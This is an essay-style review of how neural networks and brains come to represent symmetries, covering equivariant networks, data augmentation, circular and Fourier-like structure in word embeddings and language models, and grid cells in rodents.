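All three networks handled scaling, even in the harder test. DeepSets was by far the least accurate on the other transformations, and close to random guessing on large translations. PointNet did best overall. The transformer was only slightly less accurate than PointNet on rotations and reflections, although it has no component for reorienting objects. On translations it had much smaller invariance errors than PointNet and slightly higher accuracy in the harder test. Architecture had a large effect on which symmetries a network acquired, even with the same task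 and augmentation.

### How attention can ignore a rotation

An attention head compares points i and j with a score proportional to xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where the matrix B comes from the head's learned weights. If B is a multiple of the identity, the score is proportional to the dot product of the two points, which depends only on their lengths and the angle between them.

In two dimensions, the points (1, 0) and (1, 2) have a dot product of 1. A quarter turn moves them to (0, 1) and (−2, 1) and leaves the dot product at 1. If B gives the first coordinate double weight, the score is 2 before the turn and 1 after it. A shear that adds the second coordinate to the first moves the original points to (1, 0) and (3, 2) and changes their dot product to 3.

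In three dimensions, no nonzero B keeps the score unchanged under every stretch. Multiplying the coordinates by 2, 3 and 1/6 preserves volume but changes every product of two coordinates. Attention scores thus include a ready-made invariant for rotations but none for stretches, which may be why rotations were easier for the transformer. Later layers could still compute other invariants, and the real network also projects and normalises the coordinates before comparing them.

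The requirement on B is looser than this suggests. Attention turns each point's scores into weights that add up to 1, and adding the same amount to all of a point's scores leaves those weights unchanged. Santos-Escriche and colleagues prove that a rotation leaves the weights unchanged if and only if it leaves the differences between each point's scores unchanged. In a transformer trained with 16 rotated copies per object, the attention weights for new objects barely changed under rotation, as this mechanism predicts.

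The network appears to handle translation differently. Attention in the first block concentrated on a single landmark point, and the block's attention output pointed away from the original features. This is consistent with subtracting the landmark's position from every point, which leaves relative coordinates that do not change when the whole object moves. The subtraction relies on the residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output. A simplified network learned to be both accurate and translation-invariant with residual connections, but not without them.

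For scaling, the network can use its normalisation step, which divides each point's features by their spread. The evidence for all three mechanisms comes mostly from patterns of activity and simplified networks. Santos-Escriche and colleagues leave it to future work to intervene in the full network and test whether it depends on these mechanisms.

### Symmetries that networks fail to extend

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested whether networks can transfer a symmetry from one class to another. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits rotated to eight angles, but left out the upright images of one digit, such as 5. The training data included the other nine digits at every angle, so a network that had learned rotation as a general rule could have recognised an upright 5.

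A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did considerably worse on the missing images than on other new images. Training for more than 1,000 epochs did not help. Accuracy improved when the data set included more angles, which also made neighbouring images more alike.

The researchers explain this with the theory of very wide networks, which behave like kernel machines with a fixed measure of similarity. They first consider two objects, each at N angles, arranged alternately around a ring with labels +1 and −1. If similarity depends only on the distance around the ring, the matrix of similarities is circulant, and its eigenvalues λ give the strengths of its waves. When one point is missing from the training set, the prediction error for its label is

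(1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ over all frequencies).

Here λ_N belongs to the fastest wave, which alternates between +1 and −1 as the labels do. An error above 1 gives the wrong class.

With four points, each has two neighbours from the other class and sits opposite one point from its own class. If its similarity is 0.5 to the neighbours and 0.2 to the opposite point, the machine predicts −1.51 for a point whose label is +1, an error of 2.51. If the similarities are instead 0.1 to the neighbours and 0.5 to the opposite point, it predicts 0.43, which has the correct sign and an error of 0.57. Success depends on whether the missing point is similar enough to examples of its own class. The machine has no step that applies what it has learned about rotating one digit to another digit.

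Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks lack a mechanism for learning symmetries that are not built into them. This seems too broad given the transformer's results on larger rotations. The transformer received coordinates, whose dot products don't change under rotation, and it saw every class rotated during training. In an image, the same rotation moves brightness from one pixel to another. A learner's bias toward a symmetry can therefore depend on how the data encode it. Their theory also keeps the similarity measure fixed, while the kernel machine that learned modular addition succeeded only by adapting its similarity measure.

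Making an ordinary network larger does not necessarily make it exactly equivariant or help it generalise beyond the transformations it was trained on. *Certified World Models* (2026) compares an equivariant network with ordinary ones trained on a limited wedge of rotations. Increasing the ordinary networks' size 88-fold cut their error inside the wedge by a factor of 31 to 166, and they beat the smaller equivariant network there. Outside the wedge, the largest ordinary network was still 10 to 155 times worse. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports that 313 times the parameters and 16 times the data did not make ordinary networks exactly equivariant when training covered only part of the group. When training covered the whole group, augmentation closed the gap in task performance, but the networks still weren't exactly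 equivariant.

### When augmentation leads to equivariance

*Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2025) gives one reason for this. For C₅, the circulant matrices form a five-dimensional subspace of the 25-dimensional space of 5 × 5 matrices. Under fairly mild conditions, if the loss averages over every shift of every example, the gradient at a circulant matrix is also circulant. Training that starts in the subspace therefore stays there, but training that starts outside it, or that noise pushes out, may not end up in it.

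They prove that training converges to the subspace if a strong enough penalty acts on the non-equivariant part of the weights. In a test on handwritten digits and quarter turns, they started convolutional networks near the subspace. With a penalty strength of 1, the networks trained with augmentation stayed close to it, while those trained without augmentation drifted away. At 0.0001, the augmented networks drifted too. Unlike ordinary weight decay, this penalty requires the designer to know the group, so the symmetry is still partly built in.

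Distance from the subspace is also an imperfect measure of what a network computes, because reordering hidden neurons together with their connections can make a circulant matrix non-circulant without changing the output. Averaging over many networks, on the other hand, can hide asymmetry in individual networks. Perin and Deny cite proofs that, with complete augmentation, an ensemble's average output is equivariant even on inputs unlike the training data, but this doesn't guarantee that any single network is equivariant.

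### Data with and without the symmetry

A dataset can provide its own augmentation if it already contains similar patterns in many orientations. McConkey and colleagues trained convolutional networks to reconstruct the fine detail of turbulent channel flow from coarse measurements. The task has rotational symmetry everywhere, because the equations of fluid motion keep their form under rotation. But the data are less symmetric near the wall, where the flow has strong preferred directions, than in the middle of the channel, where eddies point in more varied directions.

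With 1,500 training samples, the average equivariance errors on new data from the same region were:

| Network | Parameters | Middle of channel | Near wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.79 million | 0.0034 | 0.017 |
| Ordinary, with augmentation | 1.79 million | 0.0020 | 0.0055 |
| Equivariant | 0.25 million | 0.000015 | 0.000051 |

The ordinary network came closer to equivariance where the data were more symmetric, without deliberate augmentation. The network's prediction error was also three times higher near the wall, so part of the fivefold difference may arise because the flow there is harder to reconstruct. The equivariance error fell as the number of samples grew, and fell faster in the middle of the channel, which is better evidence that the network learned the symmetry from the data.

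Data can also make a network less likely to learn a symmetry that the labels have. For example, an object and its rotated copy may have the same label but not be equally common. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, call this distributional symmetry breaking. To detect it, they randomly rotate half of a data set and train a classifier to recognise which examples they rotated. If the original data have no preferred orientation, the classifier can do no better than 50% accuracy.

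For handwritten digits and quarter turns, the maximum accuracy is 87.5%, because a quarter of the random turns leave the digit upright. The classifier reached 86.9% on the digits, 93.9% on ModelNet40 (everyday objects in 40 categories), and 98.3% on QM9 (a standard collection of small molecules). These data sets are therefore far from symmetric under rotation.

On ModelNet40, a network trained without augmentation classified 78.1% of the original test objects correctly, compared with 62.0% for a network trained with augmentation. The first network's accuracy fell to 16.9% when the researchers rotated the test objects. It had apparently used orientation as a clue, which works as long as objects are in their usual orientation.

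For molecules, augmentation often helped even on unrotated test data, and it roughly halved the error for one directional property. Lawrence and colleagues found that orientation alone helped to predict the labels on ModelNet40 but was almost useless for the QM9 properties they tested. Small fragments of QM9 molecules also had weaker preferred orientations than whole molecules, which may be another reason symmetry helps there. So if a network has not learned a symmetry, the labels may still be invariant to it, and the training data may have led the network to a different solution.

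### What built-in symmetry costs and saves

In theory, building a group of n transformations into a network should reduce the number of examples it needs by a factor of about n. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) tested this on points in a ring-shaped region, with labels that alternate n times around the circle. The equivariant model passes all n rotated copies of a point through the same small network and averages the outputs. If the theory is right, doubling n should double the equivariant model's advantage over an ordinary network.

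The estimated advantage grew by a factor of 2.4 per doubling, but the more cautious uncertainty range includes no growth, and a repetition with finer steps in sample size was inconclusive. In a more informative control, averaging over the same number of copies at the wrong angles was worse than having no constraint, so a constraint helps only if it matches the task. An ordinary network trained on all the rotated copies exactly matched the equivariant model, provided that it also averaged over the copies when making predictions.

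In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared an equivariant transformer with an ordinary one at predicting how solid objects move and collide. At each computing budget, the equivariant transformer's loss was about half the ordinary one's. It also needed less data, but the ordinary transformer closed that gap when it was trained with data augmentation for thousands of epochs. The budgets count theoretical operations, and actual training times could differ by a factor of ten.

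*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) reports that equivariant networks also benefit more than ordinary ones from additional data when predicting forces between atoms. The exponent that describes this benefit ranged from 0.31 to 0.75 across four architectures and was larger for equivariant networks. When the amount of data limits performance, ten times as much data would divide the error by 2.0 at the lowest exponent and by 5.6 at the highest. Brehmer and colleagues found that ordinary transformers gained more from extra parameters than equivariant ones, but the force-field study, which used a different task, found that equivariant networks gained more.

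Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) prove in *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation* that enforcing equivariance can reduce the range of functions that a two-layer ReLU network of a given size can express. A larger equivariant network can make up for this.

Some prominent models have dropped built-in equivariance. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a successor to AlphaFold 2, the equivariant model that predicts protein structures. According to *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction*, AlphaFold 3 starts from random noise and refines the atoms' raw coordinates, without the reference frames that AlphaFold 2 attached to each amino acid. It relies on data augmentation instead of built-in equivariance.

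AlphaFold 3 shows that a network can make accurate predictions about molecules without built-in rotational symmetry. Its developers redesigned much else at the same time, so it is not a controlled comparison. Santos-Escriche and colleagues, whose own transformer easily learned angle-preserving symmetries, point out that AlphaFold 3 and several similar models are also transformers for problems with such symmetries. Augmentation may therefore succeed in these models partly because the architecture suits the symmetries, and this success may not carry over to other symmetries.

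### Equivariant outputs without harmonic features

Most of these experiments measure a network's output, which reveals little about its hidden neurons. Adly's equivariant model is a clear example. It computes

f(x) = (h(x) + h(Rx) + … + h(Rⁿ⁻¹x)) / n,

where R is a rotation by one nth of a turn and h is an ordinary network. Rotating x makes the copies trade places, which is the exception to the theorem that invariance yields harmonic weights. The network h could therefore be a lookup table or have random weights.

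The transformer's dot products are also rotation-invariant without any learned harmonics. The three coordinates of a direction are technically the simplest non-constant spherical harmonics, but the input supplies them, and the mechanism needs nothing more complex. In another experiment, on shapes made of four blocks, Santos-Escriche and colleagues added sines and cosines of the coordinates to the input, and the network's accuracy stayed about the same.

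They also trained transformers on an equivariant task, predicting the direction that each point of a surface faces. Attention is exactly equivariant on every possible input only if the matrix that produces the features it averages is a multiple of the identity. The trained matrix was not, but the features still transformed approximately correctly on test objects. The network was therefore approximately equivariant on these objects without having the weight structure that exact equivariance requires.

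Conversely, harmonics can be present even when a network fails to learn the symmetry. In the four-point example based on Perin and Deny's theory, the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix are the same waves whether or not the machine classifies the missing point correctly, and only the waves' strengths differ.

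## Symmetry in data statistics: word embeddings and language models

Language models are trained to predict the next word in ordinary text, not to compose group elements. Yet *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. GPT-2, an older model, also has the circles but cannot answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, so skill at calendar arithmetic cannot explain its circles. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) attributes the circles to symmetry in the statistics of the text.

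### From word counts to a circle

Their theory concerns word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of d numbers. Methods such as word2vec learn these lists from how often words appear near each other. For each pair of words i and j, Karkada and colleagues compute a score

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))),

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words close together and P(i)P(j) is what that probability would be if they were independent. The score is 0 for independent words, 0.67 for words that co-occur twice as often as independent ones, and −2 for words that never co-occur.

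Word2vec approximately chooses the embeddings so that the dot product of two words' lists matches M(i, j). With fewer dimensions than words, an exact match is usually impossible. The best approximation uses the d strongest eigenvectors of M, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

For months, the score depends mainly on the interval between them. December and January score about the same as April and May, so this part of M is approximately circulant and its eigenvectors are approximately waves. The four seasons make a smaller example, with invented scores:

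| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Autumn | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by either (1, 0, −1, 0) or (0, 1, 0, −1) gives 0.9 times the original list. These lists are the cosine and sine of frequency 1, and 0.9 is their eigenvalue. The list of frequency 2, (1, −1, 1, −1), has an eigenvalue of only 0.3. The constant list has the largest eigenvalue, 1.9, but it adds the same number to every season's embedding, so it doesn't help distinguish the seasons.

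The two waves of frequency 1 put the seasons at the corners of a square, in calendar order, each 0.67 from the centre. If the embedding has a third dimension, the wave of frequency 2 raises spring and autumn by 0.27 and lowers summer and winter by the same amount, which bends the square into a saddle. Learned embeddings of the months also have this saddle shape.

The circle appears because words for nearby times co-occur more often; symmetry alone does not produce it. If opposite seasons scored 0.4 and neighbouring seasons 0.1, frequency 2 would have an eigenvalue of 1.2 and frequency 1 only 0.6. If all pairs of different seasons had the same score, the two frequencies would be equally strong, as in a one-hot code. Karkada and colleagues found that the scores for pairs of months and pairs of years fall roughly exponentially with distance in time, which makes the slowest waves the strongest.

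Irregularities in the text also show up in the geometry. "May" lies off the circle in word embeddings because "may" is usually a verb. Historical years form an open curve with kinks at the two world wars, which fill an unusual number of Wikipedia articles. (The open curve is weaker evidence than the kinks, since principal component analysis can produce waves from many kinds of smooth data.)

### Erasing the month pairs

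Karkada and colleagues next removed the direct evidence of how months relate to each other by setting the scores of all pairs of months to 0 in a matrix for 25,000 words. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the right order, with May left out of the analysis. The paper describes this edit as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but it is a milder change, because deleting those sentences would push the scores towards −2.

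The circle remains because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". For example, suppose we add the words "blossom", "beach", "harvest" and "ski" to the four seasons, and set all scores among the seasons and all scores among the new words to 0. The score between a season and a new word is 1 if they match, 0.4 if they are one season apart and 0.1 if they are opposite. The list (1, 0, −1, 0) for the seasons, repeated for the new words, is still an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9, so the seasons still form a square.

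Karkada and colleagues turn this into a general model with a latent variable, the time of year t, which the text need not mention. Each word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is largest at 0. If words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year makes the co-occurrence of two words depend only on the interval between their peaks. The symmetry is then a consequence of the model instead of an assumption. The seasonal waves also become stronger as the number of seasonal words grows, whereas the pairs of months fill only 144 entries. Erasing these entries hardly matters in a large vocabulary.

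The model's limited number of dimensions is part of this explanation. A model with as many dimensions as words could fit the erased entries exactly, but one with 1,000 dimensions keeps only the strongest patterns in the whole vocabulary.

In a smaller test, ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The researchers had chosen the seasonal words for how closely their embeddings matched the month circle, so some success was to be expected. Randomly chosen words also helped, but less.

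### Chords and stars

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory from cyclic groups to arbitrary finite groups, compact groups and spaces such as the sphere. They assume that M(gx, gy) = M(x, y) for every group element g, so transforming both words leaves their score unchanged. They prove that the embeddings then consist of matrix entries of the group's irreps. Any irrep can appear, and the text determines how strong each one is.

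They tested the theory on months, musical chords and objects in the night sky. To measure how well a symmetry fits, they averaged the scores that should be equal and calculated how much of the variation the averages explain. They also compared each item's predicted and actual positions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match.

| Items | Source | Symmetry | Variation explained | Match | Match with shuffled labels |
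|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Wikipedia, 17 million words | Cyclic | 87% | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| 24 chords | 371 Bach chorales | Dihedral | 82% | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 188 sky objects | Activity of the language model Mistral Large 2 | Rotations in space | 49% | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 39 sky objects | Four astronomy books | Rotations in space | – | 0.55 | 0.22 |

The symmetry of the months is only approximate. With exact symmetry, the sine and cosine of frequency 1 would have equal eigenvalues, but the measured values were 2.17 and 1.59.

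The chords are the 12 major and 12 minor triads. Transposition moves all the notes of a chord by the same number of semitones, and inversion mirrors them, which turns major chords into minor ones and vice versa. Together these operations form a dihedral group, like the rotations and reflections of a regular 12-sided polygon. Transposition alone explained 83.0% of the variation with 26 free parameters. Adding inversion reduced the parameters to 19 and still explained 82.2%. Another group from music theory, also with 19 parameters, explained only 44%, so not every symmetry of this size fits, which makes the 82% result more convincing.

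In the strongest pair of chord components, moving up a semitone turns the chord by 150 degrees. A fifth is seven semitones, so it turns the chord by 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, which form the circle of fifths from music theory. The 150-degree step corresponds to frequency 5, while the strongest frequency for months is 1. Cyclic symmetry favours neither frequency, since multiplying by 5 modulo 12 turns one into the other. The difference comes from which chords and which months tend to occur together.

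For the sky, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, which include the three coordinates of a point on the sphere (degree 1) and faster-varying functions of higher degree. In Mistral Large 2, the strongest components mostly had degree 1, followed by degrees 2 and 3. But the 49% in the table measures the symmetry of the model's activity and doesn't show whether the training text has that symmetry.

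The evidence from text is much weaker. In the 17 million words of Wikipedia, co-occurrence barely correlated with closeness in the sky (0.01). Storan and colleagues then screened 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence correlated significantly with the cosine of the angle between objects. That cosine is a pattern of degree 1, so the selection favoured the degree 1 match of 0.55. Degree 2 is a fairer test, and its match was only 0.39, compared with an average of 0.27 for shuffled labels. In simulations that assumed exact symmetry, the match became as good as the language model's with 32 to 64 times as much text.

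### What the data and the learner contribute

Data symmetry is hard to separate from task symmetry in a language model, because the text the model has to predict also defines the right answers. Data symmetry is easier to separate from arithmetic, because the cyclic pattern of the months is in the text whether or not a model ever has to add months.

In Karkada and colleagues' derivation, the symmetry comes from the data, which also determine how strong each wave is. The learner turns the data's statistics into embeddings, and the result depends on three of its properties: it fits co-occurrence with dot products, has a limited number of dimensions, and starts from particular weights.

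The starting weights matter because word2vec learns two lists of numbers for each word, one for when it is the central word and one for when it is part of the context. Only the dot products between central and context lists affect the fit. As in Braun and colleagues' linear networks, stretching all the central lists in some direction and shrinking the context lists to compensate leaves the fit unchanged, so an equally good solution could flatten the month circle into a thin ellipse. To obtain round circles, Karkada and colleagues assume that one set of lists starts as a rotated copy of the other, and gradient descent then keeps the two sets balanced.

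The data determine which waves the best embeddings can contain when dimensions are limited, but their proportions depend on the learner. Because the embeddings can rotate as a whole, the waves generally appear only along the principal components, and the theory does not predict wave-shaped responses in single coordinates.

### From word embeddings to language models

The proofs cover word embeddings, whereas language models process words in context through many layers. The main evidence for extending the theory to language models is that their representations have the shapes it predicts. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circle of months in Google's Gemma 2 2B, with "May" in the correct place once the prompt made clear that it was a month. A more direct test would be to retrain a language model on text with altered statistics, which neither they nor Storan and colleagues did.

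Storan and colleagues found a clear sequence of spherical harmonics in only five of seven language models. In GPT-OSS-120B, angles in the sky explained only 7% of the variation in the model's activity, and the harmonics were out of order. If these models learned from similar text about the sky, differences in architecture or training must also matter.

Even when a model's representations form a circle, the model may not use that circle to calculate. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does not rotate August by half a turn, although its representations of the months form a circle.

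To show this, the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's activity from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, and the model tended to answer 14. Across such tests, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. The sum forms at layer 18, but a circle for the answer month becomes reliably detectable only at layers 22 to 25. The model may still use the circle to identify the month in the question.

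The circle also seems to have nothing between the weekdays. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether positions between two weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B represent times of day. Changing the hour moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the model's activity along the circle barely changed the predicted hour, but pushing it in a different direction changed the prediction by one or two hours. Across tens of thousands of web page excerpts, the weekdays formed seven separate clusters.

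This fits the statistical theory well, because the text contains only seven names for days, which give only seven points. When Karkada and colleagues treated each calendar date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the embeddings formed a loop of 365 points.

### Numbers and decimal notation

Ordinary addition does not wrap around, so its group is the integers, and waves of any period are harmonics of that group. In language models, however, some periods are stronger than others. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports strong waves with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in GPT-2-XL after further training on sums of numbers up to 260. For 15 + 93, slow waves indicate that the answer is near 108, and fast waves indicate that it is even and ends in 8. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 27% when the researchers removed the fast waves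 from the outputs of all layers.

The researchers trained the same network on the same sums from random weights to find out where the waves come from. It reached 94.4% accuracy without developing fast waves and was often off by one. GPT-2-small, a smaller network, reached only 54% from random weights. With fixed number embeddings from a model trained on text, it reached 100% in all five runs. Since the architecture and the sums were the same, this is strong evidence that the fast waves came from pretraining on text.

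Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe three language models' representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They chose period 100 partly because numbers are written in base 10. In GPT-J, one of the three models, replacing the activity for a number with the number's position on the helix preserved most of that activity's effect on the answer, and much more than a polynomial with as many terms did. They conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm, because a helix for a + b appears where the model produces its answer. But the Clock and the Pizza both produce waves in a + b, so such a helix doesn't distinguish between them.

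Periods 2, 5 and 10 are present even without a model. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in text and found spikes at these periods in the counts, presumably because people favour round numbers. The same spikes appeared in every language model and word embedding they examined.

A spike does not mean that a model can tell numbers apart by their last digit. Suppose an embedding has a single coordinate, equal to the number plus its last digit. The repeating digit creates a spike at period 10, but 5 and 10 both get the value 10. Fu and colleagues therefore also tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. They trained models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). All the models in this table had the spikes, and a score of 0 means chance:

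| Model | Training text | Last-digit score |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Original | 85 |
| Transformer | At most one number per passage | 45 |
| Transformer | Numbers swapped between passages | 29 |
| Transformer | Every number replaced at random, with overall frequencies preserved | About 0 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | Original | About 0 |

The frequencies of numbers are enough to produce the spikes, but usable information about the last digit also requires the contexts in which the numbers appear and a suitable learner. The LSTM failed on the same text, but succeeded with residual connections. Changing the transformer's optimiser lowered its score from 85 to 72.

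Training on arithmetic alone can also produce these waves, depending on how the tokeniser splits numbers. Fu and colleagues used one that treats every number up to 999 as a single token and splits longer numbers into blocks of three digits. To add 700 and 800, the model has to write 1 followed by 500, and because 500 is the sum modulo 1,000, part of ordinary addition becomes modular addition. In models trained on numbers of up to nine digits, classifiers could separate numbers almost perfectly modulo 2, 5 and 10, with either of two optimisers. When all numbers and sums fitted into single tokens, the waves varied with the optimiser and the random seed, and the classifiers stayed near chance.

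Changing the base changed the periods. Models trained on six-digit addition in base 10 separated numbers perfectly modulo 2, 5 and 10, and those trained in base 15 did so modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and the classifiers stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which addition modulo 10 splits into additions modulo 2 and 5, and addition modulo 15 into additions modulo 3 and 5. Addition modulo 16 cannot be split this way. The task was integer addition in all three bases, so the periods came from the notation.

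## Recordings from brains

Fu and colleagues changed the base in which a model wrote its numbers, and the periods of its waves changed too. Nobody can retrain a rat in this way. The evidence about grid cells comes instead from recordings, rooms of different shapes, damaged circuits and pups that have never explored. The basic facts are not in dispute. On a flat floor, grid cells fire on hexagonal lattices, in modules that each contain thousands of shifted copies. (The match within a module is close but not perfect.)

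### A torus in the population activity

At any moment, the firing rates of 149 cells are 149 numbers, or one point in a space with 149 dimensions. The point moves as the rat runs around, and all its positions together form a cloud with a particular shape. Gardner and colleagues measured this shape for six modules in three rats, with 66 to 189 grid cells per module. They reduced the activity to its six strongest principal components and then used persistent cohomology, a method for counting holes:

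1. Put a small ball around every point in the cloud.
2. Let all the balls grow at the same rate. They merge, and holes open up between them and later fill in.
3. Note the range of sizes over which each hole survives. Holes that come from noise usually disappear quickly.
4. Count the long-lived holes. A torus has one connected piece (which the method counts as a hole of dimension 0), two circular holes and one enclosed cavity.

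All six modules had this pattern, and the four features persisted longer than any hole in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. A sheet of place cells covering a room would have only the single connected piece.

The torus shows that the cells in a module share their periods. If every cell repeats its firing on the same lattice, the joint pattern repeats too, and merging all the positions that have the same pattern turns the floor into a torus. Square lattices also produce a torus, and the firing fields can have any shape. The evidence for hexagons in the population is the angle between the torus's two circular directions, which was 60 degrees, whereas a square lattice would give 90.

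The population activity still formed a torus on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, although single cells lost their strict periodicity there. Each cell also kept roughly the same place on the torus, shifting by an average of 31.5 degrees between the open floor and the track, compared with 135.8 degrees after shuffling the cells. During sleep, the torus appeared in five of the six modules in the rapid-eye-movement phase and in four in slow-wave sleep. One module had no torus in either phase, perhaps because the sample contained only 72 of its cells. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports a torus even in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed.

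A sleeping rat is not moving across a floor, so connections inside the brain probably maintain the torus during sleep. Gardner and colleagues note that continuous attractor models predict this persistence, because in these models the connections between cells allow only certain joint patterns of activity, whatever the input. Models in which grid cells get their pattern from their inputs do not predict it.

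Hexagonal maps and tori are separate findings, however, so explaining one does not necessarily explain the other. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) shifted recorded spikes randomly in time. Shifts of 100 to 500 milliseconds destroyed the torus but barely changed the hexagonal maps. A map averages over many visits to each place, whereas the torus depends on what the cells do together at each moment.

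### The heading ring of the fly

Tracking heading is a simpler version of the same problem. According to Dorrell and Whittington, theorists proposed a circuit for it in the 1990s, and experiments later confirmed that circuit, most clearly in the fruit fly.

Suppose eight cells represent headings 45 degrees apart. Each excites two partner cells, one most active during right turns and the other during left turns. The right-turn partner sends its output to the heading cell 45 degrees further right, and the left-turn partner to the one 45 degrees further left. When the fly turns right, the right-turn partners fire more strongly and push the bump of activity to the right around the ring.

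The task explains more of the structure here than it does for grid cells, because headings already form a circle. If activity changes continuously with heading and every heading has its own pattern, the patterns must form a closed loop, whatever the animal, wiring or learning rule. The task doesn't determine the shape of the tuning curves, since narrow bumps and cosines can both meet these conditions.

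A grid module represents a floor as a torus, although the floor is not one. It gives the same pattern of activity to places one period apart. Locating the animal does not require this repetition, and a single module cannot distinguish those places. Xu and colleagues apply their Principle of Isomorphism to both heading and position, but for position they must also assume compactness and the absence of edges. The circle of headings already has both properties.

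### Wiring and damage

The entorhinal cortex also has the conjunctive cells that such a circuit needs. These cells are found in layer III, alongside the ordinary grid cells of layer II, and fire on a hexagonal lattice but only when the animal faces a particular direction. In attractor models, a grid cell excites conjunctive cells with the same lattice, and these excite grid cells whose lattices are shifted slightly in the direction of movement.

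Dorrell and Whittington report that Abraham Vollan and colleagues tested this prediction and found the predicted shift. The team inferred the connections between the two layers statistically from the timing of spikes, rather than tracing them under a microscope. The rival oscillatory-interference models, in which grids arise from rhythms of slightly different frequency, do not explain conjunctive cells. The team's work appeared in February 2025. Norwegian SciTech News (2025) reports that the team also discovered brief rhythmic sweeps in grid-cell activity. Newer attractor models can reproduce these sweeps.

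The wiring is good evidence that the circuit adds up movements, but weaker evidence about why the code has a lattice, because the same shifted connections would work just as well for place cells.

Damaging the circuit links it more directly to behaviour. *Impaired path integration in mice with disrupted grid cell firing* (Gill, Ancau and colleagues, 2017) reports the most selective case, in which removing a glutamate receptor disrupted grid cells and path integration but spared other spatially tuned cells. *Disruption of the grid cell network in a mouse model* reports similar deficits in mice with genetic changes linked to Alzheimer's disease. After finding food in complete darkness, adult mice with these changes had a 29% probability of first touching the wall at their refuge, compared with 57% for adult controls. The researchers recorded grid cells in different mice, so the study links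 the two deficits across groups rather than within individuals.

Natural variation within healthy animals supports the same conclusion. Clark and Nolan (2024), in *Task-anchored grid cell firing is selectively associated with successful path integration-dependent behaviour*, recorded grid cells in mice that had to remember a location on a track. The grid was sometimes anchored to the track and sometimes encoded the distance run, independently of the track. On trials that required path integration, the mice succeeded more often when the grid was anchored. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* (2025) also found that grid cells track an animal's movements during such navigation, although they switch between reference frames.

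These results make it very plausible that rodents use grid cells for path integration. They do not show that path integration requires grids, and trained networks can do it without them. The missing grid in the mice of Gill and colleagues might also be a symptom of a faulty integrator rather than the cause of the fault. If an integrator makes errors, its activity drifts relative to the floor, and a map averaged over many minutes loses its lattice. Recording many cells at once could help, because a drifting integrator could still have an intact torus.

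### Bent lattices

Grid lattices bend in trapezoidal rooms, and walls, corners, landmarks and places with rewards can all distort them. If a grid module only added up movements, its lattice would be equally regular in every room. In a bent lattice, the same step changes the activity by different amounts in different parts of the room, which violates the assumption in the path-integration proofs that a movement has the same effect from every starting point.

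In the wagon-wheel recordings, the population's activity stays on its torus, so the distortion must lie in how the brain assigns places on the floor to points on the torus. Sensory cues can speed up, slow down or reset the activity's movement along the torus without changing the set of available patterns.

Experience can reduce the influence of these cues. *Grid Cells Form a Global Representation of Connected Environments* followed grid cells while rats became familiar with two connected compartments. At first, the grid pattern repeated in each compartment. Over repeated sessions, the repeating pattern fitted the recordings less well, and a single lattice across both compartments fitted them better. This would be expected if the rats gradually relied more on their own movements to tell the compartments apart.

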